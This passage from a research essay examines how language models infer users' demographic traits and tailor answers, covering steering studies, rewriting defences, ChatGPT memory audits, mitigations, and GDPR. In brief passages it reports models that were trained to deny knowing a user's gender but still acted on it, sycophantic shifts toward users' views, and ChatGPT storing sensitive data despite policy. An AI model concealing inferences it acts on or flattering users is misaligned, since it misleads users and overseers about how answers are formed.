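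Outsiders can't inspect the internals of those three models, but in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) found a similar gap between a model's picture of the user and its behaviour in small open models. They averaged a model's activations on sentences that suggest an expert, such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years", and subtracted the average for sentences that suggest a beginner. They used the resulting direction to give an expertise score to users who asked work questions and stated their gender, race or income.

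The scores shifted with these traits but did not always follow familiar stereotypes. Gemma-2-2B rated White and Black users above Hispanic and Asian ones, while Gemma-2-9B gave high scores to low-income, Black and Hispanic users. The reading level of the answers changed with income but hardly changed with race or gender.

Steering along the expertise direction changed Gemma-2-2B's decisions in a hiring task. The model normally accepted 50% of applicants, but it accepted 75% when Fuentes and Mueller pushed its activations towards "expert" and 25% when they pushed them the other way. However, race and gender mostly changed the model's representation of the user's competence too little to show in its answers, so a tester who looked only at the steering result would have wrongly expected large gaps.

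In a more extreme example from the August follow-up, steering three small models towards a richer user raised their salary recommendations by 141%. On a salary of $70,000, that would be an extra $99,000, nearly five times the largest difference that Neplenbroek and colleagues saw between any two real chats. The models were different, but we can learn little from steering that strong about what ordinary users get.

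### Taking the signal away

Removing a difference that arose on its own is a better test than adding one. In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) tried this with film recommendations. They had GPT-4o write pairs of five-turn chats that followed the same outline. One chat in each pair contained hints about the user, such as a Kwanzaa celebration or playground games, and the other contained neutral details. Both ended with a request for five films.

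Hints that the user was Black or a child changed the recommendations in all five models, and hints that the user was White changed them in none. Yan and colleagues also measured how far each hint moved the model's activations. Where recommendations changed a lot, hints that moved the activations further generally also changed the recommendations more, with correlations of up to 0.87.

They then averaged the internal difference for a trait into a direction v, scaled it to length 1, and subtracted it from the activations h while the model wrote:

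h′ = h − α(v·h)v

Here v·h is the amount of h that lies along v, and α is the strength of the edit. At α = 1, the edit removes that amount exactly. In Qwen3-8B, applying the edit to the race direction with α = 5 lowered the share of films associated with the hinted race by up to 13 percentage points, while editing a random direction had almost no effect. An α of 5 goes well beyond removal, leaving four times the original amount in the opposite direction. In tests where each chat hinted at two traits, the edit significantly reduced the targeted content in seven of 18 cases.

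This is good evidence that the signal affected the recommendations, but it doesn't show that the signal represents the user. A conversation about Kwanzaa might lead to films about Black families because the earlier topic still influences the model. Yan and colleagues say that their design can't separate the topic from the demographic, and they don't claim that the model inferred anyone's identity. Here too, changing whose celebration it was would help separate the two, since a teacher planning a lesson on Kwanzaa raises the same topic without suggesting much about their own race.

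### Recognising a group without stereotyping it

If a model needed its stereotypes to recognise groups, removing the stereotypes would damage recognition. Shan and Mueller (2025) tested this on Gemma-2-9B in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*. They measured recognition by having the model match names with a race or gender, and stereotyping by having it match jobs with a race or gender. The model also matched jobs with levels of education.

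Shan and Mueller used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's activations into thousands of separate features, and switched off up to 100 features per layer. They chose the features either by *attribution* (those that contribute most to the word the model produces) or by *correlation* (those most consistently active when a particular group is involved). They measured bias as the distance of the model's answers from an even split or, for education, from official employment statistics.

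| What they edited | Change in bias | Change in accuracy on names |
|---|---|---|
| Gender, by attribution | −6.1% | +0.8% |
| Race, by attribution | −34.2% | −2.1% |
| Education, by attribution | +75.5% | Not applicable |
| Education, by correlation | −30.7% | Not applicable |

For race and gender, Shan and Mueller could reduce the stereotyping while leaving recognition nearly intact. The features they switched off responded mostly to formal and technical language, and hardly at all to explicit mentions of a group. So a model's ability to name a user's group is poor evidence that the group affects its answers, and an edit can reduce bias in those answers while largely preserving that ability.

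The separation was partial and easy to get wrong. Switching off the features that both methods had picked could raise race bias by more than 95%. The edit that worked for race overall reduced bias for engineers and developers but increased it for janitors and carpenters. For education, switching off the features picked by attribution made the model answer "Bachelor's" for almost every job. The task was word matching and involved no user, so the results don't show that the same edit would change advice to a real person.

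### Which claims pass all three tests

The table sets the main claims against the three tests.

| Claim | Topic held constant | Asked afterwards | Belief changed internally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group gaps in advice after real chats come from inferred traits | Group adds very little | A stronger model guesses most traits poorly | Not tried on these chats |
| Hints about race or age change film choices because of who the user seems to be | Same outline, but the hints bring their own subject | Not tried | Often passes |
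| Book and travel suggestions follow inferred gender | Tone differs as well | Passes | Outsiders can't try it |
| A belief about the user can change a small model's answer | Passes | Passes, using revealed beliefs | Passes |

Only the last claim passes all three tests, and only with several studies combined. The emoji experiment held the topic constant, Choi and colleagues' follow-up questions revealed the model's beliefs about the user, and several studies changed the answers by steering. The claim is about what a belief *can* do, and most of the chats in those studies were invented.

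Most people care about the claim that a chatbot works out who they are from an ordinary conversation and gives them different advice because of it. Current evidence is against this being the main cause of the gaps in advice on salaries, benefits, law and medicine. That evidence is much weaker when applied to the newest models, which are better at inferring traits and whose activations only their developers can examine.

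With an open-weight model, researchers could run all three tests on the same conversations in one study. They could take real job-search chats by people of different ages, add the salary question, and ask the model in a copy of each chat what age it assumes the user is. They could then remove the difference in how the model internally represents younger and older users, at its natural size. If this closed the salary gap, and removing an unrelated difference of the same size did not, the inference would be the likely cause.

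## Limiting what models infer and what they do with it

A user can try to break the first of the four links between a message and a changed answer by removing the cue. Developers can also remove cues, edit the model's internal representation, or train the model not to act on that representation. The second link is the hardest to break, because a model that understands a message well enough to answer it will often pick up what the message suggests about its author.

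### Rewriting a message by hand

To hide a trait, people have to notice the cue and then get rid of it. Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) tested both steps in *Beyond PII* with 240 American adults. Each participant read four short invented comments and judged which of eight traits, such as age or occupation, a chatbot could infer from them. In 48% of cases, participants recognised the trait that a model could infer, compared with 40% for random answers. They did best on location and relationship status, at over 60%, and worst on occupation, at 21%.

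The researchers then told participants which trait a comment revealed and asked them to rewrite the comment. A model could no longer infer the trait from 27.6% of these rewrites, compared with 50% of the rewrites by ChatGPT, which had the same information. For Rescriber, a tool designed to remove explicit personal details, the figure was 24% when it used placeholders and 12% when it used vaguer terms. Rescriber's figures exclude comments in which it found nothing to remove.

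Many participants changed the words around the clue but left the clue itself. One comment mentioned "driving them around", and a model inferred that the writer was a taxi driver. A participant changed this to giving people rides, which didn't help, while ChatGPT removed the driving. ChatGPT did worse with a comment about a ghost in Munich's Residenz palace. It wrote "a famous palace" but kept the executed monarch and the ornate halls, so a model could still infer Munich. A participant hid the city by writing "the local ghost story spot" and calling the monarch a man.

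Wang and colleagues sorted 124 of the rewrites by strategy. Some used more than one.

| Strategy | Rewrites | Share that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | 74 | 37% |
| Deleting the clue | 41 | 63% |
| Using a more general term | 24 | 67% |
| Adding ambiguity | 14 | 71% |
| Adding false or irrelevant details | 12 | 58% |

These rates overstate how often the rewrites would succeed in ordinary use, because the researchers picked the 124 to include similar numbers of successes and failures. If exactly half were successes, adjusting to the overall rate of 27.6% would put paraphrasing at about 18% and using a more general term at about 43%. The last two rows contain too few rewrites to rank, but paraphrasing is clearly the weakest.

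Outside a study, nobody tells users which trait to hide. If noticing a trait and hiding it were independent, someone who had to do both would succeed about 13% of the time (0.48 × 0.276). People might try harder to hide their own traits than those in a stranger's comment, but they would also have to hide them throughout a whole conversation. If they use false details, the model may also tailor its answer to the person they are pretending to be.

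### Letting an AI edit the message

AI editing can remove cues that the writer never noticed. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026), Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro polish texts by people whose traits were known. The prompts asked for ordinary improvements, such as better grammar, and didn't mention privacy. Classifiers trained on the original texts then guessed the traits from the original and polished versions. The table gives the classifiers' mean F1 scores.

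| Trait | Random guessing | Original text | AI-edited text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Political party | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Personality | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Empathy | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Moral values | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.58 |

The average drop of about 6 points is large given that the originals were only 11 to 20 points above chance. Editing removed about 85% of that advantage for age and between a third and a half for the other traits. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release about the study, editing weakened the link between pronouns and extraversion but not the one between negative emotion words and neuroticism.

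A chatbot could probably infer more from edited text than these classifiers did. The classifiers were trained on unedited writing, so some of the drop may come from the unfamiliar style, and training on edited text might recover part of it. Editing also doesn't change the subject matter, which is why, in Desai and colleagues' tests, disguising the style of research papers did so little to hide who wrote them.

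Edited text also misled the classifiers, which more often took the writers for older people, men and Democrats, whatever their actual age, gender or party. A model that would have guessed a young Republican woman's traits correctly might therefore get them wrong after she polishes her messages, and tailor its answers to someone else.

The drawback for everyone is more uniform prose. In most of the tests on Reddit stories and research abstracts, editing reduced the variation in writing complexity between texts, by up to half. Variation also fell in real stories, local news and abstracts after ChatGPT's release. The spread of AI-written text predicted the decline in stories and abstracts but not in news. Editing may hide some of the signal in people's writing from advertisers, but also from psychologists and doctors who look for signs of depression.

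### What ChatGPT stored about 80 people

A guess about the user that affects one reply is gone when the reply ends. If the service stores the guess, it becomes a cue in later chats, so deleting a stored profile also removes cues the model could use to make new guesses.

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied these profiles in data from 80 regular ChatGPT users, mostly in Europe and the United States. The users had requested copies of their data under European law and donated them. The data contained 2,050 memory entries, belonging to 65 of the users. The paper estimates that ChatGPT created 96% of these entries without being asked.

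They counted a request only if the user's message contained a term such as "remember" or "save". The terms they list are English, but 30 of the 65 users mostly wrote in other languages, so the true share may be a little lower. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found nearly the same figure, 95%, in 7,051 memory updates.

GPT-4o labelled 52% of the entries as containing psychological information. Almost three quarters of those recorded a desire, which could be any preference or goal. Others were more intimate, such as one saying the user had felt lonely despite having friends and family. About 7% of all entries contained data that European law treats as especially sensitive, most often about health, and just over half the participants had at least one such entry. These legal labels are rough, since GPT-4o agreed with human annotators only 74% of the time. OpenAI's stated policy was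 that ChatGPT shouldn't store sensitive information unless the user asked.

Most entries recorded what users had said, not what ChatGPT had guessed. GPT-4o classified 77% as restating or summarising the user's words and another 14% as following logically from them. The remaining 9% had weak support or none, though some of those may have come from uploaded files that GPT-4o had no access to. One user asked for "bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT stored that the user likes Nirvana. A stored profile is therefore a poor guide to the whole user model. Even if a user's profile doesn't mention their age, a guess at it could still shape the answers they get.

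Dash and colleagues also built a tool that rewords questions to keep personal facts out of ChatGPT's memory. In their example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" In a small test, GPT-4o rated nearly all the reworded questions as less personal than the originals. Rewording gives ChatGPT less personal information to store, but does little to stop it from guessing why the user is asking.

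### How the memory has changed, and how to repeat the audit

In June 2026, OpenAI began to introduce a new version of dreaming, its name for the process that builds and updates ChatGPT's memories in the background from past chats, the technology site Thurrott reported. OpenAI says that dreaming had supplemented the older saved memories for about a year, but that this version is the first that can replace them. Users get a summary page with headings such as work, hobbies and travel. According to The Decoder, they can correct an entry or tell ChatGPT not to mention it again.

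The page is easier to read than 2,050 scattered notes, but it is a summary. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* reports that OpenAI admits users can't see everything the system holds. An entry may also still exist after ChatGPT stops mentioning it.

A user can repeat most of the audit on their own account:

1. **Export the data.** Request a copy from OpenAI and open the file of conversations.
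2. **Find the saved memories.** Search for messages from a tool called "bio" that contain "model set context updated". The ChatGPT message that triggered the tool holds the stored text, and the user's message before it shows what prompted it.
3. **Sort them.** Mark which entries the user asked for, which are sensitive, and which go beyond what the user said.
4. **Compare them with the current profile.** Look under Settings, Personalization and Memory. A lack of recent "bio" entries doesn't show that ChatGPT has stopped remembering, because the background process may not leave them.
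5. **Test what the profile changes.** Clear any custom instructions, then ask the same question several times in an ordinary new chat and several times in a temporary chat, which doesn't use memory. A difference larger than the variation within each set probably comes from the profile.

Deleting a memory takes more care than it seems. Under the older system, deleting a chat left its memories in place, according to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*. Turning memory off does not delete old chats, and OpenAI says ChatGPT may build new memories from them if the user turns memory back on.

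### Telling the model to ignore who is asking

The easiest remedy for a developer is to instruct the model not to let the user's traits affect its answer. This targets the fourth link without changing the cue or the inference. An early version, from *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023), asked the model to imagine a profile with all protected characteristics removed and decide as it would have then.

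*Can Fairness Be Prompted?* (Rotar, Rampisela and Maistro, 2026) tested three instructions on small versions of Gemma, Llama and Mistral. The models received ten items from a person's job applications or news reading and recommended five more, either for "this user" or for someone described by a pronoun or a role, such as "her" or "a senior citizen". The study measured how similar each group's recommendations were to those for "this user", and treated differences in that similarity between groups as unfairness.

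In the best case, asking Llama to reflect on possible biases made its job recommendations 74% less uneven across age groups. But all three instructions nearly tripled the gap between genders in Gemma's job recommendations, and one made Llama's recommendations noticeably less accurate. When the prompt named gender as the bias to avoid, the word "her" led to a disproportionate amount of news about women's sport and achievements, probably because the instruction drew attention to gender.

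The measure can also give a bad result a good score. If mentioning age completely changes every group's recommendations, all the groups are equally far from the neutral list and the gap is zero. News recommendations by age came close to this. Some differences between groups are also reasonable, since a student and a retired person may want different jobs.

In Neplenbroek and colleagues' 2026 study, an instruction worked no better on salary and benefits advice, perhaps because the models were reacting to the topics of the chats.

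### Removing the cue before the model answers

Software can delete mentions of irrelevant traits from a message before the model answers it. The system in *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) finds stated traits, asks a language model whether each one affects what the answer needs to contain, and removes those that don't. When a user who mentions being in high school asks about the sign of the covenant for Jewish males, the system removes the mention of school but keeps "Jewish males". It can then adapt the style of the answer to the user, checking that the content hasn't changed.

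Zhang and colleagues compared this with an instruction not to use the user's identity, using three open-weight models and 18 identities. The table shows how much each method changed the variation in scores between identities.

| Test | Instruction | Removing the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | −11% | −77% |
| Exam questions | −73% | −89% |
| Ambiguous questions | −10% | −73% |
| Refusing harmful requests | +32% | −57% |

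The instruction's one large success comes almost entirely from a single model, gpt-oss-20B, whose exam scores had varied far more than the others'. On the same questions, the instruction slightly increased the variation in Llama's scores. The percentages also exaggerate the problem, since for most models and tests the scores differed from their average by less than one percentage point before the instruction was added.

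Removing the cue is still clearly the better of the two methods when the user states a trait. People who checked 500 of the rewritten questions agreed with 98.8% of them. But in one mistaken rewrite, the system deleted "woman" from a question about what it means when a woman has short hair. The same mistake in a medical question could remove the reason to suspect a heart attack.

The method can't do much about implicit cues, which Zhang and colleagues leave to future work. Dialect, for example, can suggest a writer's race without any phrase that states it, so the system has nothing to delete. Rewriting every message in standard English would remove the dialect, but it could change the meaning and would treat some people's ordinary speech as a fault.

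### Training the model, or showing users its guesses

Training can teach a model to judge when a user's trait should affect an answer. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), a small model judged whether knowing that a user is creative should change an explanation of modes and scales in music. Before training, it reasoned that a creative person might like more creative examples. After training, it concluded that the answer should stay the same, which was closer to what people thought. A developer could use such a model to filter a chatbot's memory so that only relevant facts reach the model that writes the answer.

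Training can also discourage answers that depend on the user's views. Wei and colleagues reduced sycophancy by training models on invented examples in which the truth of a claim did not depend on the user's opinion. The audit in *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) could be adapted to do this for ordinary conversations. One model rewrites the conversation without the user's stance or identity, a fresh copy of the chatbot answers it, and the audit compares that answer with the original. A large difference could count against the original answer in training. The main weakness is that the rewriting model may misjudge what is relevant and remove a fact that should change the answer.

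Such training may leave the inference in place. The models that Cywiński and colleagues trained to deny knowing a user's gender still used it in their replies, and Claude Opus 4.8's reluctance to name authors doesn't show that it can't recognise them. A developer therefore has to test the model on indirect questions, where it might act on a trait it no longer mentions. Steering can remove the internal signal, but it may disturb other traits. Neplenbroek and colleagues mostly failed when they tried to steer a model towards having no information about the user.

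Letting users correct the guess is less drastic. Chen and colleagues' dashboard did this with readings from the model's activations, whereas ChatGPT's summary page shows stored text. Correcting the text should change what the model reads in later chats, but the model can still make the same guess again from the user's style. A correction also gives the company the true answer, which a user who wanted privacy may not want to share.

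### The rules developers write for their models

OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents on how their models should behave, and use them in training. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec says the facts in an answer to an objective question shouldn't depend on how the user phrases it. It also says the model shouldn't change its position just to agree with the user. Its privacy section mainly concerns requests for private information about people, such as a stranger's address, rather than what the model infers about the person asking.

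Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude says that the model should, by default, treat its user as a fairly trusted adult member of the public. Claude should adjust its answers if signs suggest that the user is a minor, but it should avoid making assumptions about age based on inconclusive evidence. The constitution also forbids Claude from helping a business discriminate illegally against its users or violate their privacy.

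These rules mostly govern what the model does with a guess about the user. Testers can use them to determine what counts as a fault. For example, a factual answer that changes with the user's dialect breaks OpenAI's standard. But a written rule is weak evidence of how a model behaves, as the health details in ChatGPT's memories showed.

### Does the law reach a guess that nobody stores?

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information relating to an identifiable person. The information doesn't have to come from that person or be correct. In 2017 the EU's highest court held that an examiner's comments on an exam script were personal data about the candidate. By the same reasoning, a stored note that a user is probably diabetic is personal data even if the user never said so.

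The GDPR sets stricter conditions for special categories of data, including health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that information can belong to a special category if it reveals such a trait indirectly. The case concerned the names of officials' partners, which could reveal the officials' sexual orientation. Applied strictly to chatbots, the ruling would make many ordinary messages sensitive, because a man who mentions his husband also indirectly reveals his sexual orientation.

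The regulation applies to the "processing" of personal data, which includes using it without storing it, and defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates personal aspects of someone. A company that runs messages through a classifier to estimate users' ages is therefore profiling them, even if it discards each estimate a second later.

A guess that a chatbot forms while answering is harder to classify, because nobody asked for it and nobody reads it. One view is that the user's message is already personal data, so the duty to process it fairly covers everything the model does with it, including giving a worse answer based on a guess about race. The opposing view is that a brief pattern of activations isn't a separate piece of information about anyone. No court appears to have settled this. The first view seems stronger to the extent that the guess changes the answer, since it then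 affects the user just as it would if the company had written it down.

Even on the first view, the user's rights are hard to exercise. Dash and colleagues' participants obtained their stored memories through the right of access, but a passing inference leaves no copy to hand over, correct or delete. The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. That could protect someone whose loan application a model rejects, but probably not someone whom a model advises to request a lower salary. To find unequal advice, a regulator would have to test the answers, much as an outside researcher does.

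### Ignore traits, use them quietly, or ask

Some people think a chatbot should ignore users' traits. The best argument for this rule is that anyone can check it, because any consistent difference between the answers to a minimal pair is a fault, and nobody has to decide which uses of a trait are acceptable. The main drawback is that people whose traits matter to the answer, such as a woman with the symptoms of a heart attack or a child asking about gravity, would get worse answers. An answer that ignores traits may also suit one group more than others, as GPT-4o's default university recommendations suited White students.

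A second policy is to let models silently use the traits they infer where this is harmless. Few people want to fill in a form before asking a question, and a good teacher adjusts an explanation without announcing it. But the company decides what is harmless, and users can't object to a guess they never see. One travel suggestion about safety instead of nightlife does no damage, but a woman who gets such suggestions for years is offered fewer options and has no way of knowing it. The people Kirk and colleagues surveyed also found inference less acceptable than relying on what users deliberately say.

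The third policy is to use traits openly and let the user control them. Users can then correct wrong guesses, and a Black student who wants to hear about historically Black colleges can say so. But the policy requires attention from people who, in Wang and colleagues' study, could barely tell what they were revealing. It may also increase the tailoring it is meant to control. A user who corrects the gender on a settings page gives the model a strong cue where it had a weak one, and Weeber and colleagues found differences between groups far more often when users stated an identity than when the model had only their past chats.

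Each policy suits some questions better than others. Ignoring traits is right for a question like whether an employer owes overtime pay, where the user's race can't change the correct answer. Open control suits stored profiles, because there is a record to inspect. Silent adjustment is easiest to defend when it changes the level of an explanation, since a user who finds the explanation too simple will notice and can ask for more. Recommendations are the hardest cases, because users seldom see what the chatbot would have suggested to someone else.
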